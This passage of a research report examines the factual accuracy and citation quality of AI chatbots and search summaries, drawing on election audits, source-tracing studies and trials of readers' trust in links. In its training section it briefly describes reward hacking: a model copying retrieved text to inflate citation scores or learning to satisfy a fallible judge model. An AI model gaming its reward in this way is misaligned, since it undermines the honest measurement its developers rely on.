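Claude flagged the false detail in 78 percent of cases but chose the right option in only 46 percent. A warning would be useful in a real conversation even if the answer that followed was wrong, so the multiple-choice score probably understates Claude's usefulness. The test is also small, with 100 English questions per model. All of them were written to mislead, so the test shows a real weakness but does not measure how often users run into it.

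### Forum AI's tests before the US midterm elections

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published two sets of results before the elections of November 3, 2026. For the first, described in its *Introducing NewsBench*, the company tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts about news and current affairs, and found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of the answers. The rate was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok. Among answers about elections, the rate was nearly 36 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

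Forum AI begins its account with a larger figure, a 90 percent chance that an answer about the midterms is flawed "in some material way". That figure covers partisan lean and citations to foreign state media as well as factual errors. If 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, more than half were flawed only because of bias or their sources.

Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. The remaining disagreements could make the measured error rate too high or too low. The judges can't have failed many good answers by ChatGPT, because they failed only 9 percent of its answers in total, but this doesn't show how well they graded the other assistants. The company also has a commercial interest in convincing people that AI companies need outside evaluation.

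The second test covered eight models and found errors in nearly 40 percent of answers about the elections, the news agency AFP reported the day before the vote. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) describes some of the errors. Asked about the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered November 3, but the real deadline was a week earlier. Claude described Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, as a former school superintendent, confusing his career with another person's.

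Chatbots also credited candidates, officials and observers with words they had not said, "hundreds of times," according to Forum AI. Infobae points out that AFP reported neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, so this count can't be turned into a rate. In the May test, Claude credited two real quotations about the Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

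Other tests of election answers found far fewer errors. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, put real voters' questions to seven tools, including Google's AI Overviews. In its October data, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Of the answers about the practicalities of voting, 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that tracks disinformation, classed 6 percent of answers to its general English questions as inaccurate and another 6 percent as outdated. Chatbots are unlikely to have become eight times worse between IFPG's test and Forum AI's second one, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and the marking.

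The results for individual chatbots are more consistent. Claude did badly in both Forum AI's May test and IFPG's. In IFPG's test, it gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, compared with a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of the test through the API. IFPG replied that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results.

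In the May test, assistants that made fewer factual errors did not necessarily cite better sources. ChatGPT made the fewest errors but cited state-controlled media in 51 percent of its answers on foreign policy. Claude had the best average score for source quality but an error rate of 41 percent. It also cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. According to The Straits Times, Forum AI said that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Claude's scores fit that claim, but Grok's fit it less well because Grok had the highest error rate and cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer or consulting firm, in 74 percent of its answers.

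### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same from day to day, which can't be measured by asking each question once. From mid-July 2026, it put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks. The questions included whether voters need identification and how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber reported that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods, but it gave no overall error rate.

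The errors mostly involved figures that had changed or that the chatbot had calculated itself. On August 4, Gemini answered that 12,210 people had arrived by small boat between January and June. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to August 1 (14,526) and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but not those on August 1. Links to the official statistics could have supported both numbers in the subtraction without supporting the result.

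Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Some models gave different answers on different days when asked when England had last won a major football trophy, sometimes correctly naming the 2025 women's European Championship and sometimes answering 2022. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

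Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the answers were often incomplete, short of context or poorly sourced, and sounded equally confident whether or not they were current. He wants the companies to make their models check live official sources for facts that change. The link would help a reader check the asylum payment only if the linked page was newer than the answer, or at least carried a date.

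### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

A citation can mislead even when it supports its claim and names the right publisher. In September 2026, NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources, published an audit of how chatbots use partisan sites that present themselves as local news. Its analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

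The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator are two of these publications. American Independent Media runs the first, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind the second. Readers can't learn this from either name. A similarly named local outlet, the Juneau Independent, had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. If an answer accurately summarises an article from one of these sites and links to it, a reader can open the link, find the claim and still not know that a political group paid for the article. An audit of source suitability that scores pages by type of publisher, as CiteTrace does, could also miss the problem if it classifies the site as news.

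The rates ranged from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, those rates correspond to 17 and 7 answers out of 24. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is therefore probably real, but smaller differences between the other chatbots could be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often, so the difference alone doesn't show that the chatbots prefer left-leaning sites.

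NewsGuard built the prompts around particular sites, so the 48.2 percent figure does not measure how often ordinary election answers cite those sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Still, the results are easy to check because they depend on whether an answer links to a listed site.

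### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

A month earlier, NewsGuard had taken part in a test with more reassuring results. For its article *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. The two organisations put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines, and NPR analysed the responses using NewsGuard's fact-checks.

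The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and Huo (2026) reports that they were less likely than the search engines to spread falsehoods uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot that finds both a propaganda story and a fact-check of it can tell the reader which to believe, which a list of links can't do. The audits of citations don't measure this advantage of written answers.

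This result seems inconsistent with GPT-5 accepting 64 percent of the false details in Suzgun and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because fact-checkers had already written about the propaganda, while no web page warns about a detail that researchers have just changed in a question.

A case from late October supports this. A video, probably altered with AI, contained a baseless accusation of sexual misconduct against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated the claim when NewsGuard first asked about it, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools referred to their work. Microsoft said reliable information had been lacking at first. But in a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated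 false claims both before and after it had written about them.

### Progress since 2025

The most direct evidence of improvement comes from the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit that tested the same two products twice. In late 2025, 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers to voters' questions and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. The center's *AI and Elections* reports that the rate fell to zero for both in early 2026. The nearly 1,000 answers covered basic matters in swing states, such as how to register or who was running, according to CyberScoop. That range of questions is narrow, and error rates were higher in other 2026 tests.

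Suzgun and colleagues' results also suggest progress over a longer period. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test of current news, the best systems that used retrieval scored roughly 60 percent in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. In Suzgun and colleagues' results from February 2026, the best chatbots scored about 95 percent. The researchers caution that the earlier questions came from weekly English-language news quizzes, so only the direction of the change is informative.

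Other pairs of figures are less useful because the tests changed. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year before. The 2026 propaganda test had much better results, but it used different claims and tools. Forum AI's election figure rose from nearly 36 to nearly 40 percent between May and November, but the number of models tested also rose from four to eight.

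One familiar fault survived. DeepSeek's outdated answer about Starmer resembles ChatGPT's about Pope Francis in the broadcasters' 2025 audit.

The evidence of progress is mostly about factual accuracy rather than citations. Even in the study where factual errors disappeared, the tools directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center. None of the results above measures how often a cited page supports the claim it is cited for.

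## Why the audits' error rates differ and what causes the errors

The audits' headline failure rates range from 11 percent to more than 60 percent, and much of the spread comes from what each audit counted. The table shows each headline result as a failure rate and leaves out tests that scored only whether answers were correct. The BBC and EBU rates cover significant issues of any kind, including missing context.

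| Audit | Date of answers | Task | Unit scored | Denominator | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, recall | Feb–Mar 2023 | General questions | Sentence | All factual sentences | Crowd workers | 48.5% |
| Stanford, precision | Feb–Mar 2023 | General questions | Citation | All citations | Crowd workers | 25.5% |
| BBC | Dec 2024 | News questions | Whole answer | All answers | BBC journalists | 51% |
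| Tow Center | Feb 2025 | Tracing an excerpt to its article | Whole answer | All 1,600 queries | Researchers | Over 60% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | News questions | Whole answer | 2,709 answers | Journalists from 22 broadcasters | 45% (sourcing alone: 31%) |
| DeepTRACE | Aug 2025 | Debate and expert questions | Citation | Citations to readable pages | GPT-5 | 21–69%, depending on the tool |
| CiteTrace | Mar–Apr 2026 | Titles of Stack Exchange posts | Citation | Citations to readable pages | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% |
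| AI Overviews, popular searches | Mar–Apr 2026 | Trending searches | Claim with a single fact | All claims | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.0% |
| AI Overviews, medical | Sept 2026 | Patients' questions | Paragraph or bullet point | Cited statements that the software could check | HallOumi, corrected against human labels | 43.3% |

### One answer, five failure rates

Suppose an answer about a city's new tram line has ten factual sentences. Eight of them have links, ten links in all. A checker opens every link and finds that six sentences are fully supported and that seven links support their sentence. Of the three links that don't, one is attached to a sentence that also has a supporting link. The other two are the only links on the two cited sentences that lack support.

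| What the audit counts | Calculation | Failure rate | Closest audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sentences without full support | 4 of 10 | 40% | Stanford, recall |
| Links that don't support their sentence | 3 of 10 | 30% | Stanford, precision; CiteTrace |
| Cited sentences without support | 2 of 8 | 25% | AI Overviews, medical |
| Answers with any error | 1 of 1 | 100% | EBU, if the error is significant |

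The audit of popular searches accepted support from any page the Overview cited, so it would give a fifth figure. If the pages linked elsewhere in the tram answer also support the two sentences without links, only two of the ten sentences fail, or 20 percent.

All five figures correctly describe the same text. The 40 percent figure is most relevant to someone about to repeat a sentence from the answer, and the 30 percent figure to someone about to click on a link.

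The measures also change by different amounts when a company changes its product. If the company deletes the two failing links that are the only citations on their sentences, the failure rate for links drops from 30 to 12.5 percent (one of eight), and the rate for cited sentences drops from 25 percent to zero. Recall doesn't change, and the reader still can't verify four sentences out of ten. A company that reports only the accuracy of its links can therefore improve its score by citing less.

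### Which comparisons over time hold up

The audits' error rates have different denominators, so most of them can't be compared to find trends. The rate of unsupported statements was 48.5 percent in Stanford's 2023 audit and 11.0 percent for popular searches in 2026, but the questions, products, units and judges all changed, so these figures don't establish that the rate fell by three quarters. For the same reasons, Stanford's 25.5 percent for citations and CiteTrace's 30.6 percent don't establish that citations have got worse.

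The BBC's two rounds are the best comparison for news answers because the same broadcaster marked both. Its method changed between rounds, so the size of the improvement is less clear than its direction. The States United Democracy Center also tested the same two products twice, but it measured factual errors, which can disappear while the links stay bad. The Tow Center's two rounds used different scoring rules and don't show a trend.

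Comparing tools within one audit is usually safer than comparing them across audits, because the audit tests them on the same questions in the same weeks. The comparison can still mislead if the audit collects text from the tools in different ways, as CiteTrace did.

Repeating a test also requires asking each question more than once, because the cited sources change. Martinez describes a 45-day study of four engines in which the sources for the same question had an overlap of about 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no source in common. The overlap was similar when questions were repeated within 24 hours. This variation mostly averages out over thousands of questions, but it makes a single pair of before-and-after screenshots nearly useless for showing that an engine has improved.

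### The search misses the right page

A model can't use a page that the search didn't return. Suzgun and colleagues traced most wrong answers in their same-day news test to the search, though the breakdown for unsupported citations may differ. Blocked crawlers add to the problem because the search can then find only copies or other outlets' coverage.

The obvious remedy is a better search system, which can make a large difference even with the same model. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared research assistants on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature that scores citations along with other qualities. GPT-5 scored 74.8 with its usual search and 61.1 with the researchers' own search tools. Other parts of the setup may also have differed, so search might not account for the whole gap.

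More searching doesn't always help, though. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 40.4 on the same benchmark with basic retrieval-augmented generation and 57.2 with the researchers' tools, but on HealthBench, the medical test, its score fell from 16.5 to 5.9 with the tools. Repeated searching can also be expensive. According to Shao and colleagues, OpenAI's deep research tool cost about $1.80 per question on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with $0.0019 for the small model they trained.

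When a publisher blocks an assistant from a page, no search system can solve the problem. Unless the publisher grants permission, the assistant should tell the reader that it couldn't open the original.

### The link goes to a different page

Sometimes the search finds the right page and the model reports it correctly, but the link beside the sentence goes to another page. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports that this was the main citation problem in a question-answering product that Amazon researchers were building. For one model, about 80 percent of the facts that readers couldn't verify from the citation were in another document the system had retrieved, and the rest were invented. For three other models, the share found in another retrieved document was between 67 and 91 percent.

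The same fault probably explains part of the gap between the two audits of AI Overviews. But Amazon's product seems to have worked with a limited collection of documents, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to assistants that search the whole web.

CiteFix corrects the links before the user sees them. It divides the answer at its citation markers, compares each piece with every retrieved document, and links the piece to the best match. A simple version bases 80 percent of the match score on the words that the piece and the document share, and 20 percent on the document's relevance to the question.

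| Method of matching | Change in correctly cited facts | Time per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words and relevance | +13.6% | 0.015 seconds |
| Small language model trained for the task | +13.7% | 0.389 seconds |
| Large language model | +7% | 1.586 seconds |

The gains are relative to the uncorrected answers, and 90 percent of facts took no longer than the times shown. A broader accuracy score, which includes relevance and completeness, rose by about 15.5 percent with the first method. That is probably about six more good answers, because the test had only 50 questions and most of the reported changes in the score are multiples of about 2.6 percent, which fits a starting point of 38 good answers.

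Correction can also make citations less accurate, as matching by shared words did for one of the four models, which already cited well. A company would therefore have to test the method again whenever it changed its model. CiteFix also looks for a match only after the model has written the sentence, so a corrected link shows where the reader can find the fact, but not where the model got it.

Often several retrieved pages support the same fact, and any of them would be a correct citation. To find out what affects which one a model cites, Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 research 130 everyday questions. They selected 113 pairs of pages that had come up in the same search and supported the same fact. They then replayed each conversation, changing only the order of the two pages and the presentation of one of them. A language model had rewritten that page in two versions,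 one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists.

The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.84. The competing page lost almost nothing, and the total number of citations did not rise. It remains unclear whether presentation affects a page's chance of being cited at all, because the estimated effect was 4.5 percentage points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4.

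Pages near the top of the search results probably get more citations mainly because they are better or more relevant, rather than because of their position. In the original searches, the model cited 85.1 percent of pages in first position and 42.8 percent of those in fifth. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped two matched pages, the higher position raised the citation rate by 7.9 percentage points, and in a second set of 56 pairs it had no effect.

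Publishers can't reliably use this result to get cited. The two versions differed in wording as well as layout, and when the researchers changed only the layout in a repeat of 30 cases, the effect reversed. The experiment also used only one model and one search provider. Even with identical input, 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed on a second run. Still, the result shows that a publisher can gain or lose credit for reasons unrelated to what its page says, and an audit of factual support wouldn't detect this.

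Assistants visit many pages that they don't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US-based Social Science Research Council, analysed nearly 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. They came from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' replies to the same question.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
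| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No page visited, according to the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation in the answer | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Strauss and colleagues call the difference between visited and cited pages an "attribution gap" and regard it as exploitation of the web. Their interpretation assumes that every page in a company's log was relevant to the answer. If an assistant opens ten pages and five are useless, those five don't need to be cited. The study also didn't check whether the cited pages supported the text.

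The 92 percent for Gemini may partly reflect how the researchers counted. They looked for references in the text of the answer, but Google's developer interface can return links separately, as it did in CiteTrace. In the EBU's test of the consumer version a few weeks later, 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no direct link. GPT-4o's perfect match between visited and cited pages is also doubtful, because about 7 percent of its citations went to pages missing from its own log. OpenAI may therefore have disclosed only some of the pages the model had read.

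Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies publish a standard record of every page a system retrieves and cites. Auditors could use it to tell a failed search from a misplaced link, which outsiders can currently only guess at, though the record wouldn't correct any links by itself.

### The model writes from memory and attaches a link

Another possible explanation for the 7 percent of citations missing from GPT-4o's logs is that the model supplied them from its training. A correct link doesn't rule this out. According to Wallat and colleagues, after-the-fact citation is unfaithful by design, because a page found after the text is written can't have influenced it. They tested a model that cites as it writes because it had a better chance of using its sources, but found that a few planted words could still change its citations.

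Their definition of a faithful citation implies two tests. Adding an irrelevant page should not change the citations, which they checked in their planting experiment. Altering the relevant fact on the cited page should change either the answer or the evidence for it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a version of the second test. Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932, and the retrieved pages give the same year. The researchers would change the year to 1961 on all the pages and ask again. The model is using the pages if its answer changes to 1961, and its memory if it still answers 1932.

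On 800 questions per model, the share of facts taken from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3 percent for the largest one tested, and was 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89 and 100 percent of the facts they took from memory, about as often as they did for facts from the pages. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the presence of a link about where a fact came from.

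The rates depend on how wrong the false date was. The figures above come from changes of 18 to 40 years.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

When a page gives an absurd date, a model may disregard it and answer from its training instead. The first row is therefore probably the best guide to ordinary use, where pages are rarely absurd. The models still mostly followed the pages. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the facts without any pages, but it gave the altered version of 191 of them when shown the altered pages. The test covers only small open models and answers that contain a number, so the rate for large commercial assistants could be quite different.

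Checking whether a page supports a sentence can't show whether the model took the fact from that page or from memory, because a model that remembers a fact correctly can easily find a page that supports it. In an experiment by Abbas and colleagues, a standard classifier for textual support did no better than chance at separating remembered facts from facts taken from the pages. The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument itself, because the researchers had removed the remembered number from every page, and a competent classifier should have noticed the mismatch. The result mainly shows that these classifiers miss changed numbers, which is a worrying fault in a tool for checking citations.

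They had more success comparing how confident the model was in a number with and without the pages. Even so, flagging suspicious facts for the reader did not pay. If missing a fact from memory costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when:

- Share of flags that are correct > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a missed case counts as much as a false flag, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct, but the highest share was 45 percent. If a missed case counts three times as much, more than 25 percent is enough, and flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32 percent for Qwen2.5-14B but by less than 8 percent for the other five models. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies generally don't give outsiders.

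A more direct remedy is to select a passage first and quote it. This kept citation precision high in Worledge and colleagues' experiment, but people found answers made of quotations less useful than more freely worded ones. As a compromise, Shao and colleagues' model words its answers freely but cites the specific snippet that supports a claim, so readers don't have to search a whole page.

### The text goes further than its sources

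A model can use the right page and still write more than the page supports, as with the partly supported sentences in the Stanford audit and the "amplified" claims in CiteTrace. Models also add conclusions of their own, like the debate on road safety in Roy's test, or combine two figures into one that neither source gives.

This cause seems to matter more in explanations than in short factual answers. Suzgun and colleagues found that models rarely misread the right source, but their questions mostly asked for a single detail, which leaves little room to exaggerate.

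Moving the link can't help, because no page supports the whole sentence. The system has to check the text before displaying it and rewrite or delete what fails. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, the system selects evidence that supports it, and the model writes a final version. Its developers report significantly better citations, with answers about as correct as those of the strongest alternatives.

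The error rates of HallOumi, the classifier in the medical audit, give a rough idea of what such a filter could achieve. Suppose that Google had used it to delete every cited statement that failed:

| Per 1,000 cited statements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 567 | 432 |
| Unsupported | 433 | 39 |
| Share unsupported | 43% | 8% |

The filter would remove most of the bad statements, but also about a quarter of the good ones, perhaps including a warning that a patient needed. These estimates were calculated rather than tested in a trial, and HallOumi's error rates come from only 100 statements. Google would also have to measure the result with a different judge, since HallOumi would pass everything it had already let through.

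Checking also takes time. *CiteCheck* (2026), a system for detecting invented references in scientific text, takes an average of 8.7 seconds to look up one citation, before any model compares it with the text. Looking up nine citations one after another would take 78 seconds, though a company could run the searches in parallel. An answer assistant can skip most of this work because it already has the pages it retrieved. The delay its users would notice is probably closer to that of CiteFix, which takes up to about 1.6 seconds per fact with a large language model.

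### The assistant answers when it should decline

When no good page exists, an assistant can still produce a fluent answer and link to the closest match. ChatGPT never declined to answer in the Tow Center's 2025 test, and refusals were very rare in the EBU's study. The problem is similar when the question contains a mistake, since the search can't find support for something that never happened.

An instruction can easily make a model decline to answer. Khan and Bhuyan told a Qwen model to reply "I don't know" if five retrieved passages did not contain the answer, and it did so for 17 to 37 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. They didn't measure how many of those questions the passages could have answered. When the model did answer, planted words still attracted citations, so the instruction did not make its answers more faithful.

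The break-even rule for flags also applies to when an assistant should decline to answer. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as withholding a right one, the assistant should decline whenever the chance of error is above 25 percent. The ratio may be much higher for questions about voting deadlines or drug doses. To apply the rule, the assistant has to estimate its chance of error. The Tow Center's results suggest that ChatGPT did this badly, since it gave most of its wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

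An assistant that declines to answer can still point out the mistake in a question, as Claude usually did in Suzgun and colleagues' test using questions with false details.

### Training models to cite

Developers often train search models by rewarding correct final answers. This reward doesn't penalize a model for citing the wrong page, and if refusals score zero, it doesn't encourage the model to decline to answer.

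Khan and Bhuyan gave the same passages to a Qwen model and three search agents that other teams had trained from it in this way. None of the agents was measurably less likely than the original model to follow planted words, and one, R-Search, was 3 percentage points more likely to do so on one of four datasets. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. The agents couldn't run their own searches, so the result might differ in normal use.

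Rewarding citations directly looks more promising. Shao and colleagues first trained their small model on examples written by GPT-5, then rewarded it for meeting criteria that changed during training, with an additional reward for citations that support their claims. The second stage raised its score on ScholarQA-CS2 from 72.3 to 88.3, above the 79.6 of OpenAI's deep research tool. The score also covers other qualities, so the 16-point gain doesn't measure how much the citations improved or how much the citation reward contributed. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that rewarding both correct answers and well-cited steps consistently beat rewarding correct answers alone on several search benchmarks, but this result is also about overall performance.

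The final training run took 27,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $54,000, which is little for a large company but a lot for most university groups.

A model can also learn to exploit the reward. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. Similar copying made Bing Chat's answers precise but sometimes unhelpful in 2023. Their system can add a penalty when it detects this. However, the language model GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each answer meets the criteria, so training may also teach the model to produce answers that GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepts.

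Khan and Bhuyan suggest, but have not yet tried, a training reward that needs no judge. The software would plant a few words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, ask the question again, and penalise the model if it moved its citation to that passage.

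## How citations affect readers' trust

The audits measure how often citations fail, but not whether readers believe an answer because it has citations. The harm these errors do depends on both how often they occur and how much readers rely on the answers. Experiments, browsing records and surveys suggest that citations make people trust an answer slightly more, and that few readers look at the links closely enough to notice errors.

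### Two trials of good and bad links

In the larger of two trials, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Everyone rated the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw the answers with their links and others without, but the text was the same, so the trial could isolate the effect of the presentation. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy and its founding sponsor, the consulting firm Accenture, paid for the research.

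Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The increase is probably real, but it is less certain than the main results table implies, because the table counts one person's nine scores as if nine people had given them. When Li and Aral reshuffled participants between the groups at random, they got an effect this large about 3 percent of the time.

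They also tested bad links by preparing a second version of seven of the nine answers, in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the group with links saw three of these altered answers. Trust in the altered answers was 0.02 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the abstract, they conclude that links raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated".

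The test does not fully support this conclusion. Each altered answer had only one bad link, so a reader might reasonably have relied on the others. Only two of the seven altered answers linked to an irrelevant page, which is the fault most like an unsupported citation. For those two, the bad link's estimated effect is between −0.14 and +0.12, so it could have cancelled the whole 0.09-point gain.

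Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation mistakenly included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Yet inflation was one of only three subjects on which links significantly raised trust.

Colored warnings had a larger effect than links. Another group saw answers with orange marks on statements that Google's search had contradicted or failed to support, and their trust scores were 0.16 points lower on average. Trust in answers with only orange marks was 0.34 points lower than in answers that also had green marks on supported statements. Readers respond to information about support, at least when they can see it without clicking.

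The smaller trial, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the consulting firm Deloitte ran it with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. GPT-4 wrote each answer, which appeared with zero, one or five citation numbers. Hovering over a number showed its web address. The "valid" citations were the top Google results for the answer's text, so they were found after the answer was written, and nobody checked whether the pages supported the claims. The random citations came from other people's questions.

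| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,927 | 303 |
| Questions | Nine, the same for everyone | Ten of the participant's own |
| Trust scale | 1–7, average of five ratings | 1–10, one rating |
| Effect of citations | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| The same in standard deviations | About 0.07 | About 0.17 |
| Further effect of bad links | −0.02 (one bad link) | −0.27 (all links random) |

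One citation raised trust nearly as much as five. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the published figures don't establish this. Adding the two effects gives an answer with random citations a trust score about 0.13 points higher than one with none. Ding and colleagues report no test of that difference, and a rough calculation from their standard errors gives a margin of error of about ±0.2 points.

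The lower ratings for answers with random links are also hard to explain as a reaction to the links' quality. Participants could see where a link led only by holding the mouse over it, and they did so for fewer than one in ten of the answers with citations. Ratings for those answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points to lower the average by 0.27 points on their own. When people looked at random links, their ratings averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the usual rating for a cited answer. Most of the drop therefore came from people who had not seen where the links led, and a chance difference between two groups of about 100 people is the more likely cause.

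In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question, one objectively better than the other. Many trusted the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Readers may therefore find these features more persuasive than citations.

The other study, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), found that citations can make readers more discerning. It tested chatbots that analyse data, where a citation opens a small window with the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and wrong claims seem less accurate. This is probably because the window puts the evidence beside the claim, whereas a typical answer assistant links to a whole page that the reader has to open and search.

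### What people do with the links

The best evidence on ordinary behaviour is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, an American nonprofit, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, using an app that recorded the addresses they visited with their consent. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 percent produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had a summary.

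Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. The kind of search may explain some of that gap, because summaries appeared for 53 percent of searches with ten or more words but only 8 percent of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, whereas someone who asks a full question may only want the answer.

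The 1 percent figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it has its own flaws. Pew Research Center recorded only the next page a person visited, so it missed anyone who opened a source later. It collected no more than three links from each summary, and it collected them in April, when the summary might have changed. It also credited the summary with any click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, which could have inflated the figure. Google called the study's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Even if the true rate were five times as high, 95 percent of visits would not lead to a source.

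People say that they click far more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, July 2026) reports the results of an Ipsos survey of British adults for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. Among ChatGPT users, 26 percent said they would click at least one media link in a response. The article's subheading describes them as users who "say they click through", but they said what they would do, not what they usually do.

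| Behaviour | Evidence | Run and paid for by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | Observed, US, March 2025 | Pew Research Center | 1% of visits |
| Looking at a citation's address | Observed in a trial, March 2024 | Notre Dame and Deloitte; DARPA | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Clicking a media link in ChatGPT | Self-reported, UK | Ipsos; AOP | 26% would |
| Clicking a media link beside an AI Overview | Self-reported, UK | Ipsos; AOP | 34% would |
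| Clicking a source in Google's AI Mode | Self-reported, UK | Ipsos; AOP | 37% would |

The rows use different units, so dividing 34 by 1 would not measure how much people exaggerate. Someone who opens one source a month could truthfully answer yes in the Ipsos survey and add very few clicks to browsing data. In Ding and colleagues' trial, 42 percent of participants who saw citations looked at one at least once, but they ignored the links on most of their questions.

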